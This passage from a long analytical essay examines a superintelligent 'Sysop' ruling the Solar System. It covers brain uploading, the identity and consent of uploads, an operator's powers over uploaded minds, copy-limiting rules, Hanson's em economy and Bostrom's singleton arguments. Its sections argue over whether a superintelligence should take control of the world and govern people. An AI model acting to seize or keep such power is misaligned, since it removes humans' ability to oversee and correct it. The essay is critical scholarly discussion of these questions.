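The science writer Damien Broderick suggested other names for the Sysop, such as Custodian and Steward, but Yudkowsky objected that they made it sound like a human official. He thought people react badly to the idea of a Sysop because they have only met evolved minds, which like to control others. He compared the Sysop with Gordon Worley's "Unix Scenario", in which low-level rules provide the same protections with no conscious mind behind them. People find that version less threatening, but Yudkowsky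 found it less plausible. He argued that a superintelligence with no wish to interfere could be as reliable a safeguard as a law of physics.

Comparing the Sysop to the laws of physics is too generous, because nobody had to program those laws and they have a very long record of not changing. By Yudkowsky's own account, the Sysop could change its mind about governing. Fehlinger had asked what would happen if it mutated or became "a little dotty" over an eternity. Yudkowsky replied that if the arrangement failed badly enough, the Sysop would stop being a Sysop and become a friendly superintelligence that had rejected the idea, and people could leave in a "lifeboat" if they wished. He meant that its friendliness would stay fixed while its policy changed. But Fehlinger was worried about damage to the mind itself, and a damaged mind might not realise that it ought to resign.

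Others at the Singularity Institute, which published the essay, took the same position. In *Re: Sysop yet again* (2001), Jeff Bone quotes Brian Atkins as saying that the institute was "not about building a Sysop" but about building a mind with a low risk of being unfriendly. Atkins added that if the mind stayed friendly, it would not choose to become something that wasn't worth the risk. Bone reasonably replied that this looked circular. If "friendly" means "makes the right choice about ruling the Solar System", then a friendly AI makes the right choice by definition, but the definition doesn't explain how to build one. Atkins also said that the Sysop was about creating the most perfect universe possible, and Bone doubted that anyone could define such a universe in a way everyone would accept.

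### How his view changed

Yudkowsky gradually became more modest about the Sysop idea. In September 2000, he still wrote that the best world he could try to create was one with a Sysop "instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights". By March 2001, he was calling the Sysop a consequence of friendliness given his picture of reality, which a wiser mind might reject.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) moved the decision further from the programmers. The AI would first work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and the answer might be a superintelligence, a legislature, a god, a constitution, or some code that isn't an AI. Yudkowsky still described the kind of world he would like, with background rules that behaved like laws of nature and were few enough for a person to learn them all. Nobody would optimise the details of individual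 lives. That is close to Worley's version, but Yudkowsky didn't want to build those rules in at the start, because they were guesses and would be hard to remove later. He admitted that the programmers would still choose the starting point.

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), part of his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky made the ruler temporary. He imagined a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, and finally disappears when nobody needs it. He said that he was barred from programming this preference into an AI too. The picture is attractive but fits awkwardly with his earlier arguments. If the superintelligence disappeared, someone could build a hell polis the next day, unless the new rules could enforce themselves or people had changed so much that nobody would want to. Hanson objected that many people would regard any attempt to build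 an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them, however fair its procedure. Yudkowsky compared his plan to dividing a pie equally rather than seizing all of it, but this leaves out that somebody has to get control of the pie before dividing it.

His later position looks like a complete reversal. *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, a summary of a 2025 blog post, describes a talk around 2001 at which he proposed the Sysop to an audience of five. They objected that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The summary contrasts this proposal with his recent call for a global ban on superintelligence and accuses him of absolutism both times. A recollection after more than twenty years is weak evidence for what he said at the talk, but the two positions do contrast.

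The same arithmetic can support both positions, however. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought that careful builders had a decent chance of making the first superintelligence friendly, so it made sense to take that risk once and let the superintelligence prevent further ones. If the first superintelligence is almost certain to be disastrous, the same reasoning implies that nobody should build it.

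## Living as an upload on hardware that another controls

The Sysop can offer the woman a new home only if there is some way to move her into it. Researchers still measure progress on that problem from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a two-day Oxford workshop of specialists in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology. According to the Alignment Forum's page on *Whole Brain Emulation*, the workshop avoided philosophy and social consequences, which matter most to someone deciding whether to accept the offer.

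### From a brain to a running program

In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, Sandberg (2013) describes the basic method as scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model of its structure, and running the model on suitable hardware. Sandberg adds that the people copying a mind do not necessarily have to understand it.

With present methods, the scan destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces the neurons, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then give each neuron a rule for when to fire. Under a simple rule, a neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold.

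The map does not provide many of the numbers in those rules, including how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers would like to fill them in by recording the same brain while it is alive, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In mice, the best recordings cover about 1%.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes as the original. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or tell you that it didn't. A person being uploaded needs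 an emulation, but her friends might not be able to tell it from a simulation.

### How far the science has got

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, and have since mapped about ten worms. Forty years later, no one has faithfully emulated the worm. Some models crawl realistically and respond to simple cues, and others predict the activity of the worm's neurons for up to about 20 seconds. Part of the difficulty is that neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses, which the wiring doesn't show. As a result, when one team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, the signals often departed from the paths predicted from the wiring.

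The largest complete map is of the fruit fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a full wiring map of a male's brain and central nervous system, which has 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Modellers had already used an earlier map of a female brain to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

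In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself, and ate. Some people online called the fly an upload. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* objected that such claims bypass scientific scrutiny and called for agreed definitions and tests.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and exchanges signals with the virtual body every 15 milliseconds. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the body. The model uses only a handful of them, much as a driver controls a car with a steering wheel and pedals. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, control the leg movements. The team chose many of the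 links between brain and body by hand. The virtual fly has almost no capacity to learn, and what it sees has little effect on its behavior.

*The digital sphinx* shows why a simulated fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that its brain model is faithful. It joins a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trains the connection between them to reproduce the leg movements of walking. Worms have no legs, so any ability to walk must come from the training.

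The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. That seems very unlikely. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, or about 0.2% of the whole. The McGovern Institute at MIT cites an estimate that mapping the rest will take another 10 to 15 years, and an emulation can come long after a map, as with the worm. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing, although better software has since cut the cost of checking.

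A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at this level of detail is about 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes. Reconstructing a zebrafish larva recently cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away", which is more a guess about future inventions than an extrapolation from these numbers.

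In the scenario, a superintelligence does the work, so human budgets and timetables matter less than whether uploading is possible at all. Nothing in the evidence rules it out, but Zanichelli and colleagues stress that nobody knows which details a faithful copy needs. Neurons and synapses might be enough, or the copy might also need hormones, non-neuronal cells, or individual proteins. A superintelligence could presumably find out. It might also be the only one able to check the result, so the woman would have to take its word that the copy was accurate.

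### Would the upload be conscious?

Even a perfectly accurate copy might have no experiences. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) contrasts biological theories, on which only living tissue can be conscious, with functionalist theories, on which the right causal organisation is enough in any material. If a biological theory is true, a Solar System full of uploads might contain no experience at all, even if the uploads seemed happy. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody can explain how a silicon system could be conscious, but notes that nobody can explain how neurons produce consciousness either.

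His main argument imagines tiny machines replacing a person's neurons one at a time. Each replacement responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. There are three things that could happen to the person's consciousness:

1. It could vanish at a single step. But then one neuron, or some small part of one, would make the difference between a full inner life and none.
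2. It could fade. At some point the person might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked as vivid as ever.
3. It could remain throughout, in which case the finished upload is conscious too.

Chalmers finds the first two hard to believe and accepts the third. The argument assumes that a machine can duplicate everything a neuron contributes to the brain's workings, which would be false if neurons did something that no computer can calculate. A biological theorist could also accept the fading. The replacements take over the parts of the brain that produce beliefs and speech, so the person would go on saying the same things whatever happened to their experience. Some people with brain damage deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is usually impaired too. The person in Chalmers's example reasons normally and is still wrong about almost everything they feel,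 which makes fading seem strange but doesn't rule it out.

No test would settle whether an upload is conscious, because it would say it was conscious whether or not it was. Chalmers predicts that people will stop doubting once their friends and relatives have replaced parts of their brains and seem fine. He is probably right about what people would believe, but the friends would seem just as fine if he were wrong that they were still conscious.

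### Would it be the same person?

A conscious upload could still be somebody else. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin would have the same kinds of experience as you, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival wouldn't save you. Whether the upload is you may depend largely on the method. Destructive uploading takes the brain apart to scan it, as today's methods do. Non-destructive uploading would leave the brain intact, but no technology that could do this is in sight. Gradual uploading would replace the brain piece by piece, as in the argument about consciousness.

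The case for pessimism begins with non-destructive uploading. Suppose a machine scanned Dave yesterday without harming him, so that there are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see why destroying the original would turn DigiDave into Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and leave a digital twin behind.

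An optimist could answer that Dave survives as whoever continues him most closely, which is DigiDave only if BioDave is gone. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers prefers an answer based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, that Dave survives as both, much as he might if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into separate bodies. Neither is strictly identical to the old Dave, but perhaps survival matters more than identity, although the two would still have to settle who owns his property.

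The case for optimism begins with replacing the brain gradually. If 1% of Dave's brain is replaced each month for 100 months, it seems absurd that any one month's work could kill him, so he should still be there at the end. The same process could then be sped up to take a few hours, then minutes, then seconds. If no particular speed is fatal, destructive uploading, which replaces the whole brain at once, shouldn't be fatal either.

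The pessimist can reply that a person survives gradual uploading because of the intermediate stages, just as a ship remains the same ship if its crew replaces one plank at a time, while a replica built from scratch is a new ship. A more thorough pessimist could say that even gradual uploading kills the person, since many small changes can add up to a large one. But ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, so by this argument everyone might be dying in the same way.

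Chalmers calls gradual uploading the safest method and is reasonably confident that people would survive it. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to undergo it. In a 2009 survey, 931 philosophers considered a similar case, in which a teleporter destroys a person's body and rebuilds it from new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31% thought the person would die.

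Gradual uploading is the safer choice even if you can't settle whether people survive destructive uploading. If the pessimists are right, the destructive method kills you, while insisting on the gradual one only takes longer. A friendly superintelligence with microscopic machines could presumably upload people gradually, and it would have little excuse for offering any other method.

### What an operator could do

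As an upload, the woman is a running program, and whoever controls the hardware can treat her as one. The table compares an operator's powers over an upload with a state's powers over someone with a body.

| Power | Closest thing a state can do | What changes for an upload |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search, wiretap, interrogate | The operator could inspect memories and intentions that she never expressed |
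| Pause | Imprison or sedate | She might not notice that any time had passed |
| Slow | Delay a trial or an application | At a thousandth of normal speed, she would experience a year as less than nine hours |
| Copy | Nothing close | The operator could question, employ or punish any number of duplicates |
| Edit | Indoctrinate or drug | The operator could remove a belief along with the memory of having held it |
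| Reset | Give drugs that impair memory | The operator could undo anything she had learned, as often as it liked |
| Delete | Execute | She would leave no body, and perhaps no evidence that she had existed |

Anyone who can manage files can pause, slow, copy, reset or delete an uploaded person without understanding her mind. Reading or editing her mind is harder, because the operator has to know how her brain stores a particular memory or desire. If Sandberg is right that people could copy a mind without understanding it, a company running the first uploads might have the first five powers long before the other two. A superintelligence would probably have all seven.

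The simple powers can partly make up for the lack of the difficult ones. Suppose the operator wants a password that the woman refuses to reveal. Unlike a human torturer, who has only one victim, the operator could copy her, threaten the copy, delete it when it refuses, and try something else on a new copy. After ten thousand attempts, one copy might give in. The original would never know that anyone had asked, so she could not testify about it as a surviving torture victim might.

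States also depend on many guards, clerks and soldiers to carry out their orders, some of whom refuse or talk to journalists, while an operator with full control of the hardware needs nobody's help.

The operator's most worrying power is editing, because it can remove a complaint along with its cause. If an uploaded woman wanted to leave, the operator could delete the wish, and she would sincerely say she was happy to stay. Her contentment would be good evidence of decent treatment only if someone other than the operator could check that nobody had altered her.

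She might welcome some of the same powers if someone trustworthy held them. A saved copy could bring her back after an accident, and she would lose only what she had experienced since the last save. She might choose to be paused during a long journey or have a phobia edited out. But an interrogator would also want to copy the saved file that could bring her back.

### Encryption and ownership

Ordinary encryption protects a stored mind but not a running one, because the computer has to decrypt a program in order to run it. A more advanced technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data while the data stay encrypted. If the operator ran the woman this way, it would see only scrambled numbers, so it couldn't read her thoughts or make a precise edit. It could still pause, slow, copy, reset or delete the encrypted version of her.

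At present, the technique makes programs run much more slowly, often by a factor of thousands. With a thousandfold slowdown, one day of her life would take nearly three years. Her words would also come out encrypted, so a device outside the program would need the key to decrypt them, and the Sysop would control that device too.

Owning the hardware would give more protection against an ordinary operator. If the woman ran on a computer in her own cellar, with its own power supply, she would be roughly as secure as a person with a body is now. Anyone who wanted to use any of the seven powers would first have to break in, which would leave traces. She could keep backups elsewhere against deletion, but each would give a thief another chance to steal her.

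An upload owns her share of matter because the Sysop, the superintelligence in charge, enforces her claim, so ownership protects her from her neighbours but not from the Sysop itself. The Sysop also has a reason to refuse her a computer that it can't inspect, since someone else could use the same security to hide a simulated world where people are tortured.

Cryptography might offer a compromise. Cryptographers can already prove certain facts about hidden data without revealing it, so perhaps the woman could prove that her computer held no captive minds while keeping her thoughts private. But nobody has come close to defining a captive mind precisely enough for the mathematical proof this would require.

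### Is the choice to upload free?

Chalmers imagines having to choose between uploading and "an increasingly slow biological embodiment", and says he will be happy to upload as long as gradual uploading is available. Others might feel that they have no real choice. If uploads ran a thousand times faster than brains, they could do nearly a year of thinking while a biological person slept for a night. Employers would have little use for that person, and the uploads could debate an issue and vote on it before she woke up.

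Consent can still count when the alternative is bad, as when a patient with a painful disease freely accepts a cure. It matters more who made the alternative bad and whether they could easily improve it. Yudkowsky's Sysop does fairly well here, because people who stay in their bodies keep the Earth, remain protected, and can change their minds later. It would do much worse if it could cure ageing but gave the cure only to uploads, since staying would then mean dying for no good reason. In a world without an administrator, competition might put just as much pressure on people even though nobody was threatening them.

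Consent also requires knowing what you are agreeing to, and nobody can tell the woman whether she will survive. She could ask people who have already uploaded, but they would all say that it went well, whichever view of consciousness and identity is correct. The superintelligence making the offer is likely to be the most persuasive speaker she has ever met.

The person who consented to uploading may not be the person who wakes up as the upload. Suppose BioDave agrees to a non-destructive scan, and DigiDave wakes up on the operator's hardware. If they are different people, DigiDave never agreed to be there. If the pessimists are right about destructive uploading, the person who agreed to it is dead. The operator should therefore ask each upload for consent after the scan and build a new body for anyone who wants to leave. Even then, somebody independent would need to check that the operator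 hadn't edited the answer.

People who refuse uploading are owed more than somewhere to live. The offer should stay open so that they can change their minds, and their children should be able to decide for themselves when they grow up. The administrator should also never upload or reconstruct them against their will. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct someone from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's memories. Doing this to someone who had refused would override their refusal if the result were the same person, and would still seriously invade their privacy if it were a new person with their memories.

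A person who refused to upload would stay off a company's servers, but the Sysop could still reach her. It has already swept the Earth with microscopic machines, and machines that could replace her neurons one at a time could also read or alter them while they were still in her head.

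## Dividing matter and limiting copies

The woman's equal share of the Solar System is worth little if her neighbours can shrink it by copying themselves. An upload is a file, so people can copy it as fast as they can build hardware to run the copies. If the Sysop keeps dividing everything equally among whoever exists, a person who makes a thousand copies gains a thousand extra shares, and the shares of people who make none shrink.

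The planets have a combined mass of about 2.7 × 10²⁷ kg. Divided equally among six billion people, that is about 4 × 10¹⁷ kg each, as much as a ball of rock some 65 km across (although most of it would be hydrogen and helium from Jupiter and Saturn). If everyone doubles once a day and the Sysop keeps redividing the matter, after 30 days there are about a billion copies of each person, each with a billionth of the original share, or roughly 400,000 tonnes. After 60 days, each copy has about 400 grams.

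Refraining from copying wouldn't protect anyone's share. If only one person doubles in number daily, his copies hold 15% of all the matter after 30 days, 59% after 33 days and 99.5% after 40. His neighbours would have to start copying too, even if they didn't want to. If the Sysop treats shares as property, however, his copies can only divide his own share, which leaves each with a billionth of it after 30 days and doesn't reduce his neighbours' shares.

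### One division, then a minimum

Drexler described the problem in 1986 in terms of birth rates. In a passage that Yudkowsky later quoted on a mailing list, he argued that endless redistribution would reduce everyone to the lowest standard of living at which any group could reproduce. Even if 99% of people limited their families, the other 1% would expand until they had absorbed nearly everything. He proposed giving everyone an equal share of the resources of space, but only once, and letting people provide for their descendants out of their own shares. Lewis (2009), who prefers this to the few other proposals, quotes Drexler's condition that "active shields" protect people from aggression and theft. The Sysop provides this protection in the singleton scenario.

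A footnote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* adapts the idea to uploads. After handing out the equal shares, the Sysop would track them as property, and anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would have to give the newcomer at least one "Minimum Living Space". Yudkowsky suggested that this minimum be enough computing power for a citizen to run at full speed, with more than human abilities, and to keep forming new memories until the end of the universe, or until mining probes got back from Alpha Centauri. He offered this only to show that the problem has a solution.

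He also wondered whether new computing power might be so plentiful that nobody would need the rule. That abundance could not last if anyone copied at full speed. If the minimum were one tonne, a made-up value, a person whose copies doubled daily would reach the limit of her own share after 48 days, with about 280 trillion copies. Without a limit, she would need all the ordinary matter in the observable universe in less than six months, before any probe could reach the nearest star.

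The arrangement is harsh on people born after the division. A baby born a minute before it gets 4 × 10¹⁷ kg, while one born a minute after might get a single tonne. Knowing the date in advance would give people a reason to have as many children as possible before it. The children of those who stay on Old Earth may want to upload one day, but would have no share waiting for them. The Sysop could reserve a share for each person who stays and let that person's descendants divide it, so that families on Earth would face the same limit as uploads.

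Inheritance would matter less than it does now, since uploads need not die, but gifts would have much the same effect. If each generation splits its holding equally with one new person, the tenth generation has about a thousandth as much as a family that never copied. Drexler liked that his scheme would reward the frugal rather than the profligate, but it would also leave the tenth generation poor because of its ancestors' choices. If the Sysop gave extra matter to every poor newcomer, people would create newcomers to collect it. It could instead set aside a fixed fund for poor newcomers, which would protect everyone else's holdings, but the fastest copiers would crowd out the other claimants.

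Yudkowsky's minimum also protects newcomers only at the start. A new citizen could sell hers or lose it in a bet, and he didn't say that parents must keep a minimum for themselves. If the Sysop rescued everyone who ran out of matter, careful people would have to support reckless ones, but without any rescue the reckless would stop running. It might do better to forbid people to sell or gamble away their last tonne, much as some bankruptcy laws protect a debtor's home. That would restrict people's freedom a little but take nothing from their neighbours.

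### Hanson's copying economy

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, worked out what might happen if nobody limited copying, assuming that uploads arrived before anyone could write a program with human-level intelligence. In his example, an investor offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether she is copied. She agrees if the copy would earn enough to consider its life worth living, even if it begins in debt for the price of its own brain and body. She will keep agreeing to more copies as long as lawyers earn more than that. Wages therefore fall to near the lowest that any one such lawyer will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of her.

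Hanson later expanded the idea into a book, *The Age of Em*, in which "em" is short for emulation. He told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job must fall to the cost of an em's hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If training costs a million dollars and the cost is split among a million copies, each has to earn back only one dollar. In the book, most ems work most of the time for near-subsistence wages, and most are temporary copies made for one short task and then deleted. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, an em that had become too inflexible to cover its costs would also face erasure.

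Hanson argues that such lives may still be worth living. The lawyer makes a copy only if she thinks it would be glad to exist, and he likens choosing many poor copies over one rich one to choosing children over a life of leisure. Uploads who refuse low wages make few copies, so most of the population soon consists of people who value life even when it is hard or short. Some might regard deletion as little worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk. Hanson doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because those who invest well can afford more copies in the long run, but he does expect them to give up "frills" that don't make them more productive.

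The comparison with parents is fair for the lawyer's first few copies, but it weakens as selection goes on. Hanson expects investors to seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". If a process selects minds for their willingness to call a hard life worth living, their saying so is weak evidence that it is. In 2016, a critic on the economics site Econlib asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with minimal personal lives. Such people might be content, but a world full of them would have little of the varied human society that Hanson describes.

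People who never copied themselves could do very well. Hanson expected total wealth to grow, so anyone with a good spread of investments could stop working and still get richer. People with only their labour to sell would be in trouble. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes how machines able to do every job could push human wages below the cost of staying alive.

An initial division of matter deals with this, because the woman can live on her share however cheap lawyers become. Yudkowsky's minimum would also give each new citizen some property at the start, whereas Hanson's copies might start with only debts. Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, but admitted in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

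### What selection might remove

Bostrom was more pessimistic in *The Future of Human Evolution*. In one of its scenarios, the copied uploads learn to take minds apart into modules and recombine them. A mind that buys planning or arithmetic from a specialist does better than one that handles everything itself. Eventually nothing works like a whole person, and the result could be an enormously intelligent civilisation in which nobody is conscious.

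In his other story, the minds are still conscious but no longer enjoy themselves. Art, humour and play may have helped our ancestors partly because they were hard-to-fake signs of good qualities. If employers can inspect a mind directly, it gains nothing from such displays, and minds that do dull work all day outcompete those that take time off.

Hanson's reassurance doesn't apply at this stage, because his upload era depends on people not knowing enough about the brain to redesign it. He wrote that the era would end once people could modify minds substantially, perhaps by splitting off "partials", and that it was hard to project what would follow. Bostrom's first story starts at about that point.

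The change could be slow or fast. Suppose that minds who enjoy life own 99% of all wealth and increase it by 4% a year, while joyless minds own the other 1% and increase it by 5% a year. The proportions would reverse in about 960 years. If everyone lived and invested a thousand times faster, this would take less than a year.

Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent such an outcome under certain conditions, because it has no outside rivals. *What is a Singleton?* calls the method "deliberately reshaping the fitness function", which means changing which kinds of mind have the most descendants, for instance through taxes and subsidies. Hanson agreed that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban on uploading would only delay it. He thought covert copying might continue even under a world government.

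But secure property weakens Bostrom's argument. The joyless minds can increase their wealth by 5% a year only while there is something new to own or someone willing to sell. Once every kilogram of the Solar System has an owner, they can't get the woman's share unless she parts with it. She could stay as rich as before even if they vastly outnumbered her. Competition would become dangerous again if nobody protected her property, or if minds raced to claim matter around other stars.

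A singleton might therefore save the minds that enjoy life just by enforcing ownership, although most other minds could still be joyless. Subsidising enjoyment would be more ambitious and harder to get right. The singleton would have to test for enjoyment, and selection would then favour minds that passed the test, whether or not they enjoyed anything.

### Votes and welfare

Property rights alone don't protect a democracy. If every mind has one vote, a person who doubles daily can outvote six billion others after 33 days. Yudkowsky's minimum hardly helps, because at one tonne per copy a single share is enough for hundreds of trillions of voters. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how much of democratic government could or should survive in a world of copies.

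Carl Shulman and his colleague Bostrom suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that anyone who copies herself might have to share her voting power with the copies. This would stop people from copying themselves into a majority, but after 30 doublings each copy would have about a billionth of a vote, however different their lives had become. The law could instead give each copy a full vote after 50 years of separate life, but then someone could still gain a majority by making copies and waiting. If every mind is to have an equal vote, the law therefore has to limit the number of copies.

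Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by asking whether people would accept similar limits on human reproduction. If anyone could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would restrict the practice, perhaps through quotas or by requiring parents to post a bond to cover the child's needs. The Minimum Living Space works like that bond. They also suggest the principle that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came to exist. By that standard, the Sysop may limit copying but may not treat an existing copy as worth less than the original.

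Copies would also make a basic income harder to fund. If every copy qualified, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human body needs, towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind. A government trying to do the most good with its budget might pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's. Yudkowsky's rule avoids most of these problems by making creators pay in advance.

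Limiting copies doesn't help with a single mind that benefits far more than a human from the same matter. Shulman and Bostrom call this a "super-beneficiary", a more neutral term for what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utility monster". Such a mind might experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, never get bored, and feel pleasures as strong as the worst human pains. They suggest that natural selection may have made human pleasures weaker than the worst pains because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers wouldn't have to build that difference into a digital mind.

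They also list fast copying as a way to create super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses one mind whose interests outweigh a human's with a crowd whose combined interests do. The distinction matters because the Sysop can tell a copier to provide for the crowd she chose to create. The single mind didn't choose its needs, and an equal share might leave it with far less happiness than it could have had.

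If total well-being were all that mattered, people should give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. This gives up almost no total well-being, and they think ordinary people might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything. Their estimate seems plausible in this scenario, because each of the six billion people would still have more than 40 billion tonnes of matter. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, by contrast, the people alive at the division get everything, and later minds depend on their generosity.

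Keeping to the compromise would be harder than agreeing on it, because the new minds would outnumber and outthink the humans whose 0.01% share they were supposed to respect. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. They acknowledge that designing someone's preferences to secure their consent may be wrong, but argue that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences. That is true, but a programmer who wanted contented slaves could say the same. If a Sysop enforced the split, nobody would have to design the new minds to like it, and they would be free to argue for a larger share.

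## Coordination problems and the danger of a single point of failure

Holding powerful parties to a bargain that each would like to break is the main thing Bostrom wants a singleton for. His argument has three premises:

1. Some problems destroy a great deal of value unless every major power cooperates.
2. Independent powers can't reliably cooperate on those problems.
3. A singleton can solve them.

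If all three are true, a multipolar world, with several independent powers and none able to overrule the rest, risks losses that a singleton could prevent. A singleton might still fail to prevent them, and its other dangers might not be worth accepting. Bostrom makes the argument only for singletons "of a good type".

### An arms race between two powers

Suppose two equally strong countries, A and B, can each build a new weapon or hold back. The table gives made-up scores for how well each country does, with A's score first.

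| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A does better by building in both cases, and so does B, so they both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Bostrom points out that arms races are costly even if they never lead to war.

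A singleton can end the race by deducting more than one point from the score of any country that builds, because holding back then becomes the better choice whatever the other country does.

But countries deal with each other repeatedly, so they can also punish cheating themselves. Suppose each holds back until the other builds, and then builds in every later round. A cheater gets 4 once and 1 from then on, instead of 3 every time. If the chance of another round is always more than one in three, a country does worse on average by cheating. The second premise is therefore too strong for ordinary arms races, at least when each side can see what the other is doing. It is much more plausible when a cheater can win outright, because the loser cannot retaliate.

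*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes how the Cold War could have given each superpower a strong incentive to strike first. Suppose that submarines had been easy to track, that one nuclear explosion had destroyed other warheads over a wide area, and that nobody could have detected a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever superpower struck first would have survived relatively unscathed, and fear alone could have started a war that neither side wanted.

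By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers could reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, partly because they had hidden missiles in submarines. Their arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, but they never fought a nuclear war. Scholars disagree about how much of this was luck. Two rivals evidently can avoid catastrophe without a common ruler when striking first would be suicidal, but nobody knows whether it would still be suicidal with weapons designed by a superintelligence.

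### When one power gets ahead

An arms race might also let a state, a small group or one person get superintelligence or molecular nanotechnology first, then use it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. Bostrom counts avoiding this as an advantage of a singleton. He admits that the winner might become a singleton too, but argues that people could share the benefits more fairly by creating one beforehand.

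This supports an early agreement on fair terms much more than it supports singletons in general. Rivals have the most reason to agree while nobody knows who will win. If two countries each have an even chance of getting the whole Solar System, most of their citizens would surely prefer a guaranteed half. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has less to gain from sharing.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also think that agreements to share power have to come before the explosion. To show how little time diplomats might have afterwards, they imagine the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader.

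Yudkowsky's Sysop would deal with the inequality by giving everyone an equal share, but only if the people with the breakthrough built it to do that.

### The race for the stars

Bostrom also worries about a race to colonise space that would "burn up our cosmic commons". He takes this from Hanson's economic model of how colonists would behave at the edge of settled space (*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, 1998).

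In the model, colonists travel in "seeds". A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star with useful material around it, grows into a colony, and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. Colonies have different values and are free to act on them. Ignoring competition for the same oases, the number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found is

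*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the resources it has available for seeds, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Waiting longer increases *R* but delays the next generation.

Suppose one colony waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds. If one seed in a hundred survives, the colony founds ten others. Another colony leaves earlier, when it can launch only 100 seeds, and founds one. If its descendants all leave early too, they will eventually be far ahead and reach each new oasis first. The same thing happens whenever colonies at the frontier found more than one successor on average, because some of them can give up the extra successors for more speed. The frontier therefore settles at *G* = 1, an average of one successor per colony. Colonies there put everything they have grown into seeds, and all but one of those seeds are lost.

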